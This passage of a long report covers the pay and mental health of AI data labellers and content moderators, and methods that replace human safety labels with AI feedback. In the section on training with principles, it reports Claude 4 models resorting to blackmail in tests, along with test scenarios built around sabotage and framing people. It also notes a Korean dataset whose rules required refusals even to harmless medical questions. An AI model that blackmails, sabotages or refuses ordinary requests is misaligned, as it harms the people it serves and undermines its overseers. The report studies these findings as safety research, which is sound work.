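Mercor has faced similar accusations in the United States. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, plaintiffs in a class action allege that the company monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. A data breach also allegedly exposed interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Even justified monitoring produces data that a breach could expose, and keeping fewer screenshots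 would limit the exposure.

### Worker organisations and sourcing standards

Labellers who work alone at home have trouble organising, because they may not know who else is on the project and a secrecy clause may stop them from asking. Kenya's Data Labelers Association is trying to bring them together. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company and then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot in conversations with real people.

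The association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. Koebler writes that many of these workers earn only a few dollars a day. In February 2026 the association held one of its largest events at an arboretum in Nairobi, where it signed up members and helped them tell their stories. The association has drawn attention to the work, but winning better contracts will be harder because vendors can move projects to other countries and freelancers have few of the bargaining rights that employees have.

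In 2021, Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits that includes OpenAI, published voluntary guidelines for companies that buy labelled data. It recommends that developers pay at least a local living wage, pilot each task, write clear instructions and give workers a way to raise problems. A way to raise problems could have helped the Sama labeller whose question about a sexual story has no recorded answer.

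There is little evidence that companies follow these guidelines. Partnership on AI and DeepMind published an account in 2022 of how DeepMind had applied them to its research, but DeepMind helped write it, so it was not an independent audit. OpenAI was a member of the coalition while Sama's junior labellers were taking home less than the legal minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist, so membership evidently does not guarantee that a developer checks what its vendor pays.

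Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores individual companies out of ten. It awards up to two points each for fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and gives a point only when it finds enough evidence. It first assessed Sama in 2023 and assessed it again in 2025, looking at its operations in Kenya and Uganda.

By then Sama had made or promised 22 changes, including new policies on overtime, leave and complaints and adjustments to its lowest salaries. Fairwork still gave it three points out of ten, with one each for pay, conditions and contracts and none for management or representation. The first point for pay requires the local minimum wage and the second a living wage. Sama did not get the second, which means Fairwork did not find enough evidence that everyone there earned a living wage.

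The 22 changes suggest that outside scrutiny can improve a vendor's policies, though Sama was also under pressure from lawsuits and bad publicity. A developer could apply more pressure by writing a living wage, paid waiting time and a daily limit on passages into its contracts, and then checking the payslips. OpenAI could have afforded these terms at the prices it paid in 2021.

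## Psychological harm to labellers and what reduces it

Better pay would help labellers but would not change what they read. All four Sama labellers who spoke to TIME said the OpenAI work had scarred them mentally. Studies of social media moderators make these accounts believable, but there is no good estimate of how common such harm is among people who label text for chatbots. Companies rely on protections such as warnings and counselling with little evidence that they work.

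### How reading and writing can injure

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves unwanted memories of a terrible event, efforts to avoid reminders of it, low mood and constant alertness. A person can develop it without being present at the event. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual also covers repeated or extreme exposure to the details of other people's trauma, such as that of police officers who work on child abuse cases. Exposure through electronic media counts only if it is part of someone's job, so a labeller could qualify for the diagnosis after reading such details for work.

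Secondary trauma is a looser term for similar symptoms in people who deal with the suffering of others. Researchers have found it in police officers, social workers and lawyers. Lawyers may be the closest comparison to labellers, because they mostly hear and read about violence rather than see it. A review of studies found secondary trauma common among lawyers with traumatised clients, and linked it to heavier exposure and to a lawyer's own history of trauma.

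One of the Sama labellers told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading a text description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. He read similar passages all week, and said that by Friday "you are disturbed from thinking through that picture".

Red-teamers have to invent harmful material as well as read it. To test whether a chatbot will help an abuser, they may have to work out what an abuser would want and ask for it convincingly. In 2025 a team led by Sachin Pendse argued that this can cause distress of its own, and suggested borrowing methods that actors use to leave a role behind. The argument by analogy is reasonable but has little direct evidence.

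The few early measurements of red-teamers were reassuring. In two pilots, with 20 and 100 people, Glaese and colleagues asked raters how a task that involved provoking the chatbot compared with similar tasks without harmful language. Nobody said it was worse for their wellbeing. Seven people said it was better and seven said it was about the same, while the rest did not think they had seen any harmful language. Most of Anthropic's red-teamers in 2022 said they enjoyed the work. But a question at the end of a short task cannot capture effects that appear later, such as nightmares. One of DeepMind's raters also pointed out that the request alone could upset someone, even if they then chose a different topic.

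### What studies have measured

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found no earlier research on how frequent exposure to hate speech affects annotators. Some research now covers how often data workers see such material. For *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), Wilson, Mair and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. Of these, 120 labelled data and 67 moderated content, and many did both. Two-thirds saw graphic content at work, and 45% saw it every day.

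These figures describe exposure, not illness, because the questionnaire did not cover symptoms. The researchers recruited through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, whose members may have worse jobs than other data workers. The questionnaire also had no answer option between "every other day" and "never", so someone who saw a graphic item once a week had to write in an answer or pick a wrong one. Only four people wrote in something like "sometimes".

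Better measurements of symptoms come from content moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. On a ten-question scale of psychological distress (0 to 40), 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. A third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

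The high response rate is a major strength of this survey. Only 40 of the company's roughly 200 moderators did not reply, so the share of the workforce that was moderately or severely distressed must lie between about 20%, if none of those 40 were, and about 40%, if all of them were. Earlier surveys by the same researchers recruited anonymous volunteers online and found a higher rate among respondents, 35%. Distressed moderators may have been more likely to answer those surveys, but the volunteers were also older and had spent much longer in the job.

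Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and they had more symptoms of secondary trauma. This fits the idea that heavier exposure does more damage, but the moderators themselves judged which content was distressing. Someone who is already unwell may find more of the same content upsetting, which would also produce this pattern. The survey also missed people who had already quit, perhaps because of the work.

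The study had no comparison group of similar employees in other jobs. However, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support at the company, the closest thing to such a group, said that their wellbeing had improved. Some people may find it easier to read abuse aimed at strangers than to take it from customers all day.

In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators suing Meta and Sama in Kenya filed medical reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. Of the 185 moderators in the case, 144 volunteered for an assessment. Kanyanya diagnosed all 144 with PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depression. The PTSD symptoms were severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases, mostly at least a year after the moderators had left the job.

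A psychiatrist's diagnosis is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire score. Even if none of the other 41 claimants had PTSD, the rate in the group would be 78%. But people who sue over an injury are much more likely than their colleagues to have one, and these assessments were made for a court case. Many of the moderators had also lost their jobs, which can itself cause anxiety and depression. The reports therefore show serious illness among the claimants, but not how common it is among moderators generally.

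The table grades the evidence by study design. It includes *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), which describes a single patient with PTSD.

| Evidence | Who | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of most of a workforce (Spence and DeMarco) | Moderators | Roughly how common distress is at one company, and that it rises with reported exposure |
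| Psychiatric assessments for the Kenyan lawsuit | Former moderators | That many of the claimants are seriously ill |
| Online questionnaire (Wilson and colleagues) | Labellers and moderators | That frequent exposure is common among the people who replied |
| Questions after short tasks (Glaese and colleagues) | Raters and red-teamers | That few people feel immediate harm from brief, mild exposure |
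| Interviews with a journalist (Perrigo) | Four labellers | What the injury feels like, and what to look for in a larger study |
| Case report (Martinez-Sadurni and colleagues) | One moderator | That a clinician has linked PTSD to this work |

None of the studies in the table uses the strongest design, in which a vendor would assess labellers before their first shift and every few months afterwards, including after they leave, and compare them with colleagues who label harmless text. This would show whether the labellers became ill during the work or were already unwell. It would also give the labellers' lawyers evidence, which may be one reason vendors have not published such a study.

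### The dispute over counselling at Sama

OpenAI has published promises on its labellers' welfare, including vetting by counsellors, warnings about the material and a right to opt out. In March 2023, a year after Sama's labellers had stopped work on the project, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 also mentioned mandatory breaks and regular surveys of workers' wellbeing.

Before Perrigo's investigation, OpenAI had understood that Sama offered individual counselling and gave sensitive material only to workers with special training. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for the labellers' mental health support. The table compares what the four labellers and Sama told Perrigo.

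| Subject | Labellers | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| How often they saw a counsellor | Rarely, because of the pressure to be productive | Therapists were available at any time |
| Individual sessions | Two were offered only group sessions; managers repeatedly refused one person's requests | Everyone was entitled to individual and group sessions |
| Quality | All four found the sessions unhelpful | The therapists were licensed and professionally trained |

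Some of these statements are compatible, since Sama could have entitled everyone to counselling while setting targets that made people reluctant to go. An hour with a counsellor would have put a labeller 28 passages behind at 250 passages per nine-hour shift, the workers' upper figure, or eight behind at Sama's figure of 70. Labellers could also earn commission for speed, so a session might have cost them money unless Sama lowered that day's target.

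The accounts of individual sessions are harder to reconcile. Sama's appointment records could resolve the disagreement without revealing what was discussed, but the company has not published them. Four people are a small part of a team of about three dozen, and others may have had better experiences. Still, OpenAI described its "previous understanding" of the arrangements, which suggests that it had relied on its vendor's account. A developer that promises counselling should at least check how many labellers attend.

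### Why task designers often fail to warn

A warning lets people refuse a task before it upsets them. On crowdsourcing platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, the task designer, who writes and posts the task, usually decides whether to include one. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, 16 of them in industry, about tasks that included hate speech, violence and other sensitive material.

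Most wanted to protect workers, but they had no common standard for what needed a warning. One assumed crowdworkers had seen enough of the internet to be unshockable. Another reviewed the content with colleagues to agree on how much was acceptable. Some considered an accurate task description sufficient warning, and others added only a vague phrase or a keyword such as "toxicity".

Designers also had practical reasons to give little warning. Several worried that warnings and screening would shrink the pool of workers and delay the project. They faced few consequences for omitting a warning, even at companies with written policies. Only one designer described a department that checked every task before release. Universities had exempted the academics' projects from the stricter rules for research on human subjects.

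The most serious objection was that a warning could bias the answers. If a researcher wants to know whether people notice prejudice in a job advertisement, telling them that the task is about prejudice would spoil the experiment. This hardly applies to most safety labelling. A worker who sorts text into levels of sexual violence has to read guidelines that name sexual violence, so a warning reveals nothing new. Warnings might also improve the labels. One designer noticed that workers wrote shorter, vaguer answers when a task had not prepared them properly.

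Designers may not find out that a task needed a warning. One designer was surprised when a worker said a task had given him PTSD. Another had stopped collecting feedback, expecting workers to exaggerate. On one platform, people who abandoned a task never saw the feedback form, so the designer heard only from those who finished.

### What workers want from a warning

In a second study, *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues discussed possible warning systems with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers and three people from crowdsourcing platforms. The workers generally wanted specific warnings, but they also needed to be able to act on them. One had found part of a task very stressful and felt she had "no option than to complete it". Several workers said that people who stop because of the content should be paid for the part they have done, and some designers agreed.

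A designer in the earlier interviews told workers that they could leave at any time without harming their record, but workers who left lost their pay. For someone who needs the money, this is a weak right to opt out. Partial payment would make leaving a real choice, and it would cost the designer little because the answers already given may still be useful.

Filters that hide whole categories of task are another option. Some workers liked the idea, while others feared losing work to a label as broad as "sensitive". Filters also depend on workers knowing their limits in advance. One worker did not realise that she could not do tasks showing injuries until she had seen a violent fight. Another said he had become used to the material, which could mean that he was coping well or that he had stopped noticing its effects.

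One platform executive suggested telling workers the odds of seeing a given kind of harmful item, such as 1 in 100. This would be more informative than "may contain sensitive content", but it could mislead someone with a long shift. At those odds, a labeller who reads 200 items has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. The warning should give the expected number of harmful items per shift.

The crowdworkers were all in the United States, Britain or the EU, and could usually choose another task. A filter is less useful to a labeller in a Nairobi office whose whole contract concerns sexual abuse. She needs to know about the material before she accepts the job, and to have other paid work available if she later asks to move.

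Warning labellers about content may not make it less distressing to read. A 2023 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Victoria Bridgland found that content warnings made people more anxious beforehand and did not reduce their distress afterwards. The studies mostly tested students and online volunteers, not people at work. They suggest that a warning is useful mainly because it lets people refuse, and that a vendor that warns its labellers but penalises refusals does little to protect them.

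### Limits on exposure and rotation

Academic teams sometimes set strict limits on their annotators' exposure. Annotators for *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on toxic memes, received 50 items a day and had a 15-minute wellbeing session. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a guide for researchers, recommends at most three hours of annotation a day, regular breaks and meetings where people can raise problems. Its claim that such simple precautions are enough to safeguard annotators' mental health is too confident, since nobody seems to have compared a three-hour limit with a longer one.

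Spence and DeMarco's survey offers some indirect support for limits on exposure. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored much higher on distress, but those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. If exposure caused the difference, a vendor could get most of the benefit of eliminating such material by keeping people off it on most days.

Rotation reduces each labeller's exposure to abusive text. Instead of giving one labeller abusive text five days a week, a vendor could give it to five labellers one day a week each and have them label harmless text on the other four days. Four more people would read abuse, so rotation is worthwhile only if the harm rises steeply with frequency. It also costs more, because the vendor has to train five people in the same guidelines and find them other work. This matters more when a developer uses active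 learning, which fills the queue with harmful items.

### Blurring and summaries

Facebook's moderators can blur images or turn them grey. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier trials of these tools and describes the evidence as limited and mixed. In one trial, real moderators worked with normal images for two weeks, then altered ones for two weeks. Greyscale increased positive feelings among 76 moderators, while blurring reduced them among 37 others, who found it frustrating. Neither reduced negative feelings, though the trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

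In another trial, people who could adjust the blur with a slider reported more positive feelings afterwards than people who saw unaltered images, but people with a fixed blur did not. Control over the tool may therefore matter more than the blur. Lewitzka and colleagues also suggest that blurring could backfire if people imagine something worse than the hidden detail.

Greyscale doesn't help with text, which a labeller has to read in order to judge. A vendor could have a model summarise each passage first, so that the labeller reads "a sexual assault described in detail" before deciding whether to open the full version. The summary might be enough for obvious cases. The hardest would still need a full reading, such as the story that confused the Sama labeller, where the right label depended on how a character's consent changed from one paragraph to the next. A bad summary could also leave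 out the sentence that made a passage harmful. Highlighting the sentences most relevant to the label would keep the original wording but shorten the exposure.

### Counselling and extra pay

Counselling is the most common protection, but the evidence for it is only slightly encouraging. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but were not significantly less distressed overall. Their earlier work found no link between counselling and mental health. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because people often seek help when they are already unwell, which can make a useful service look ineffective.

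Many moderators valued the service anyway. In the survey, 61% said it made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. Those who worried about confidentiality were more distressed and had more secondary trauma. A vendor could address this worry by paying for a counsellor outside the company and receiving only attendance totals. The counselling should also continue after the contract ends, since many of the Kenyan moderators still had severe symptoms a year later. Few studies follow people for even a year, though *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked participants in a resilience programme for 18 months.

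Freelancers rarely get psychological support. Qian and colleagues note in *Locating Risk* that most of it, from therapy to workplace wellness programmes, exists for formal employees. *AURA* (2024) also considers the wider workplace, including whether people find meaning in the job. A freelancer who reads abuse alone at home may have no colleague to talk to, and a secrecy clause may discourage her from telling anyone else.

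Extra pay compensates people for the risk without reducing it. Crowdworkers in the second study by Qian and colleagues suggested $30 to $50 an hour for disturbing tasks, compared with the $12.50 one of them was earning. Some task designers feared a premium would tempt people into work they could not cope with. This concern is legitimate, but it can also be a convenient reason to pay less. Low pay also creates pressure, because people who are short of money cannot afford to turn down a bad task.

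A bonus for labelling explicit content can discourage labellers from using their right to opt out. Sama's bonus was about $70 a month, roughly 40% of a junior labeller's basic salary, so moving to safer work meant a large pay cut. A vendor could avoid this by continuing the bonus for a few months after someone asks to move. Many data workers receive no premium. Wilson and colleagues found no clear relationship between exposure to graphic content and salary, even after accounting for hours and experience.

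### Lawsuits over psychological injury

Moderators brought the first large injury cases, and the companies mostly settled. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 current and former moderators in the United States, without admitting wrongdoing. Each would receive at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis. Facebook also agreed to provide counselling and tools that mute videos or show them in black and white. YouTube settled a similar case for $4.3 million in 2022. Both cases settled before a court ruled on whether the work had caused the injuries, but a Spanish court has found that a moderator's mental illness was due to work.

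In Kenya, former Sama moderator Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in 2022, saying the work had given him PTSD. The larger group of 185 moderators sued the following year, after Sama closed its moderation business. Attempts to settle their case failed. When their lawyers filed Kanyanya's reports in December 2024, Kenya's courts had decided only that Meta could be sued there. Meta declined to comment on the claims but said it requires its contractors to provide counselling, round-the-clock support and private healthcare.

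Sama's text labellers are not part of that group's claim. In 2023, four people who had worked on the OpenAI contract instead petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, later helped Wilson and colleagues with their survey. A ruling against Meta would help labellers who sued a developer, but they would still have to show that reading text had injured them.

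In the main American case about labellers, former Outlier workers sued Scale AI in federal court in California in January 2025. They allege that they had to write and review disturbing prompts about violence and child abuse, and that some of them developed PTSD. They asked for damages and medical monitoring. Scale said that it warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task, offers wellness programmes and does not accept projects that may include child sexual abuse material.

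Employment status affects these claims as well as pay. An American employee injured at work can usually claim workers' compensation without proving the employer was at fault, but generally cannot sue the employer for negligence. An independent contractor can sue, but has to prove that the company was careless and that this caused the illness. This is difficult for someone who worked alone for several platforms and has no medical record from before she started.

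## Replacing labellers with AI feedback

AI feedback means labels or preference comparisons that a model, instead of a person, produces by following written principles. If a model judges disturbing text, fewer people have to read it. In one OpenAI experiment, AI feedback reduced the number of replies that people judged for safety training by about 98%. However, people still write the principles, check the model's judgements and look for new kinds of harm. The judging models also learned from earlier labellers' work and from scraped text. Little public evidence shows whether developers now hire fewer people for safety labelling.

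### How a model judges replies

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* is the best-known early version. The researchers started with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. They first had it correct its own replies:

1. The chatbot answers a harmful prompt. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends a (made-up) app.
2. An instruction tells the chatbot to find anything harmful or illegal in its reply. It writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
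3. A second instruction tells it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against hacking.
4. The cycle repeats until there are four revisions, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

The researchers then fine-tuned a new model on the revised replies. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still usually less harmful than the original replies. In large models, skipping the critique made almost no difference.

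In the second stage, a judge (a model that evaluates text) replaces the labeller who compares replies. The judge receives a prompt, two replies and one principle, and gives a probability that each reply is the less harmful one. These probabilities become the training labels for the reward model, so an 80% preference for one reply has the same effect as 80% of labellers choosing it. Labels that treated the favoured reply as the certain winner gave much worse results.

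Crowdworkers judged the finished chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm, and it almost never dodged a question. But the comparison somewhat favoured the finished chatbot. Anthropic had collected the human labels under instructions that probably rewarded evasive replies, then told the crowdworkers in the final test to prefer replies that engaged with the question. With too much training, the finished chatbot also became preachy and told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

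The method removed human labels about harm from the training data but still used a lot of human work. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated another 140,335. People had also made the 135,296 comparisons used to train the reward model on helpfulness. To test the chatbots, workers from Surge AI made 8,135 comparisons of harmlessness, writing the user's side of each conversation.

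### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" leaves most of the decision to the judge. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a more detailed method that they developed at OpenAI. They divided the company's policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A judge estimated the probability that each statement was true. The chatbot's reward was then:

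total reward = helpfulness score + *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Each *p* is one of these probabilities and each *w* is a weight. Suppose that refusing a dangerous request has a weight of 2, criticising the user −1.5 and giving the dangerous information −4. A polite refusal with probabilities of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.02 adds 1.67 to the reward. A refusal that scolds the user, with 0.9 for criticism, adds only 0.47. (These weights are invented. The researchers fitted theirs to replies that a model had written to be good or bad in known ways.)

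If the policy changes, the developer can edit the statements and refit the weights within minutes. OpenAI's researchers needed to label only 518 replies to check and improve the judge's instructions, but they judged several statements about each one, so the number of replies alone does not measure the work involved. For comparison, they also trained a chatbot on human safety labels, for which annotators rated four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts.

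The table shows how researchers on the team rated the finished chatbots. The last column combines the other two in an F1 score.

| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

Rule-based rewards had the best F1 score, but this score gives equal weight to unnecessary refusals and harmful replies. By the same measure, the chatbot with no safety training beat the one trained on human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from *WildChat*, three automated checks found unsafe content in 4% to 5% of replies after training with rule-based rewards, compared with 0.2% to 1.2% after training on human labels. A developer worried about dangerous information might reasonably prefer human labels.

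The human labels also had avoidable faults. Some annotators preferred replies that gave an American suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. The first chatbot trained on these labels refused every harmless request in the test because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers had to add more by hand. The results therefore partly reflect how OpenAI instructed its annotators.

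The judge also had to be large. The largest model judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, while the smallest judged only 43.8% correctly, which is worse than chance. Mu and colleagues warned that moving these judgements from people to models could magnify the models' biases.

### Classifiers that read the policy

An ordinary harmful-content classifier infers the rules only from thousands of labelled examples, so a new rule usually means new labels and more training. A policy-reading classifier receives the written policy along with each item. If a forum that allows fictional threats decides to ban them, its staff can change one sentence of the policy, and the classifier should start flagging those threats.

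OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models that anyone can download. They write out their reasoning before deciding, so a developer can see how they interpreted a rule. The developer still has to supply the definitions and thresholds, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

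These models still depend on human labels. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its decisions matched those of human experts. The company acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every message is slow and expensive, so OpenAI often uses small, conventional classifiers to choose which messages Safety Reasoner examines.

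*BELLS-O* (2026) compared how much harmful text safety classifiers caught, using 100 harmful exchanges per category. The table compares the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard with OpenAI's current moderation model and Qwen3Guard on its strict setting.

| Category | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI moderation model | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 71% | 76% | 85% |
| Sexual content | 81% | 68% | 100% |
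| Self-harm | 87% | 87% | 91% |

With so few exchanges, a gap of five points could easily be chance. The table also leaves out false alarms, which a strict setting tends to increase.

In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) present a smaller alternative, a 9-billion-parameter model built on Google's Gemma 2. They trained it on contradictory examples, in which the same post might violate a strict hate-speech policy but not a lenient one. The model therefore had to use the policy rather than learn what hate speech usually looks like. For each type of harm, they wrote one moderate policy and four stricter or more lenient versions, then made smaller changes to some of these, such as removing one protected group.

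This required a label for every post under every policy, so they used a method called binocular labelling:

1. People write a policy, and a language model rewords it without changing its meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a labelling tool based on GPT-4, labels the same posts under both wordings.
3. People review only the posts whose two labels differ, and clarify the policy where it was ambiguous.
4. The cycle repeats until the two sets of labels nearly match.

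The method saves people from reading most of the posts, but it cannot find a mistake that SafetyKit makes under both wordings. Suppose the labels differ on 4,000 of 100,000 posts. If SafetyKit also makes the same mistake twice on 1% of all the posts, 1,000 wrong labels will enter the training data unchecked.

This also affects the test results. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on posts and policies it had not seen in training, but SafetyKit had drafted these labels too, and people had corrected only some of them. Only the labels in Ethos, an outside collection of hate speech, did not come from SafetyKit. The table gives F1 scores for CoPE and GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024.

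| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84% | 84% |
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

CoPE did better than GPT-4o on most of the internal tests but only equalled it on Ethos, an outside dataset. Matching a much larger model there is still a good result. CoPE may have had an advantage on the internal tests because its training labels were made in the same way as the test labels. The researchers tested CoPE only in English and did not check whether it treats some groups unfairly.

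### Training on principles and stories

Developers can also teach a model the reasons for good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this after Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests. The researchers used fictional situations that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training.

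| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice was as effective as 28 times as much data about situations like those in the test. It also improved the model's behaviour more in a broader automated assessment, so the model had probably learned more than how to pass one test.

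Claude wrote the dilemmas and the advice, then revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Claude's first drafts therefore needed correcting, but no labeller had to do it.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories explained why the characters acted as they did. None was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. This training reduced the blackmail rate in tests from 65% to 19%.

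Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why the documents work. They say that such training cannot replace well-designed rewards later, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. They studied what a model does when tempted and did not examine whether it writes slurs or sexual material. The results do not show that a developer could use stories in place of the labelled examples that teach a classifier to recognise abuse.

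### When models agree on a mistake

Models can apply a long policy more consistently than people. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave three human annotators and three leading models the same detailed definitions of three harms, then had them label the intent in 392 conversations. The harassment definition was more than 300 lines long. The people disagreed among themselves about non-violent crime in 118 conversations, compared with 33 for the models. The differences were much smaller for harassment (17 and 15) and hate speech (9 and 5).

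The annotators sometimes reacted to alarming words instead of applying the definition, for example by flagging death threats that had no identifiable target. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image classifiers, likewise found that people make mistakes when a small change to a policy reverses the right answer. Berlin and Swanda, who work for Cisco's AI security business, suggest that people should define the categories and let models assign the labels. When models from different companies disagree, staff can check the definition for gaps.

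But models can agree with one another and still be wrong. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models' labels with those of crowdworkers on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without words like "you" and 51% of those with at least four. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

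All seven language models in the study had this bias to some extent, so comparing them with one another might not have revealed it. Haiku was also very consistent, changing only 2.4% of its decisions when it relabelled a sample of comments.

The bias did not appear when Haiku labelled chatbot conversations, so it may matter less for judging chatbot replies than for filtering web pages and forum posts. The bias could soon affect more research, because Google is closing the Perspective API at the end of 2026 and researchers are likely to replace it with language models. In Yue and Vance's simulations, 1,000 well-chosen human labels were enough to expose a false trend created by Haiku's bias. A developer may therefore need far fewer human labels to check an AI judge than to replace it.

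Companies and researchers still check AI labels against human ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in use at a company. The system's labels must match those of policy experts closely enough before the company uses it for a new policy. Experts later label fresh samples, because the policy, the content or the model may have changed. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers labelled every post in the test set by hand, and a third settled their disagreements.

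Some checks are much less thorough. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) used the larger gpt-oss-safeguard as its judge after comparing the model's verdicts with one researcher's on 150 replies. The two agreed on 85%. With only one person's verdicts, nobody can tell how many of the 22 or so disagreements were the judge's mistakes.

### The work that remains

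In *SURE*, a project at the South Korean company KT, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a Korean safety dataset of 17,278 prompts and 35,615 replies. They acknowledged that such work can be distressing and exhausting for crowdworkers, and had a model generate some of the data to reduce people's exposure to harmful content. They gave the model examples and had it write replies meant to earn a particular safety score.

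Crowdworkers still helped write the prompts, which included requests for ways to commit suicide or bully a colleague. They also scored other replies from 0 to 4 and corrected the model's replies that did not match the intended score. Han and colleagues did not report how much of the data the model wrote or how much this reduced the harmful text that people read. They hired the crowdworkers through a data company, which set the pay and did not have to tell them who the workers were.

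Training on the collection raised three models' average scores on two safety tests by 6.7 to 10.6 percentage points. However, the project's rules required the ideal reply to every prompt to contain a refusal or an evasion, even when someone with food poisoning asked which medicine to take. The tests did not measure over-refusal. People still have to notice and change questionable rules, because automation applies them as efficiently as good ones.

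People also have to notice new harms. A classifier that takes a written policy as input can enforce a new rule on the day someone writes it, without thousands of labels being collected first. But it cannot screen for a harm that nobody has described yet, such as the distress in ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI at first missed.

The judges also depend on earlier labour. Anthropic trained its first judge on web text, and used human preferences to train the chatbot whose replies the judge compared. To select the prompts for its rule-based rewards, OpenAI used a moderation model like the one Markov's annotators had helped train. A developer that switches to AI feedback may stop paying labellers, but it still benefits from their past work and from the work of unpaid writers.

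The job could become harder for the remaining labellers. If models label the obvious cases, people will see more of the ambiguous and unfamiliar ones, much as they do in active learning. Labellers who are replaced would lose that income, as some of Sama's staff did when the OpenAI contract ended.

Demand seems to be moving towards specialists. Sacra's *Prolific Pivot to Specialist Tasks*, an undated analysis for investors, reports that work on Prolific has shifted from simple bulk labelling to red-teaming, safety testing and cultural questions. It forecasts that models will take over the simplest, highest-volume tasks first. Briefly's *AI model training needs are changing* summarises a 2025 report by the recruitment company HireArt, which found that subject experts were displacing general labellers. Entry-level generalists in the United States earned $12.50 to $15.50 an hour.

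This evidence is weak on safety work. Red-teaming is safety work, so Prolific's shift could mean more safety work even if total labelling falls. HireArt's report covers people who train AI for any purpose, including coding and medicine. Anthropic still used crowd workers for Claude Opus 5 in 2026, but did not say how many. Outsiders could measure the change only if developers or vendors published the hours they buy each year for each kind of safety task.
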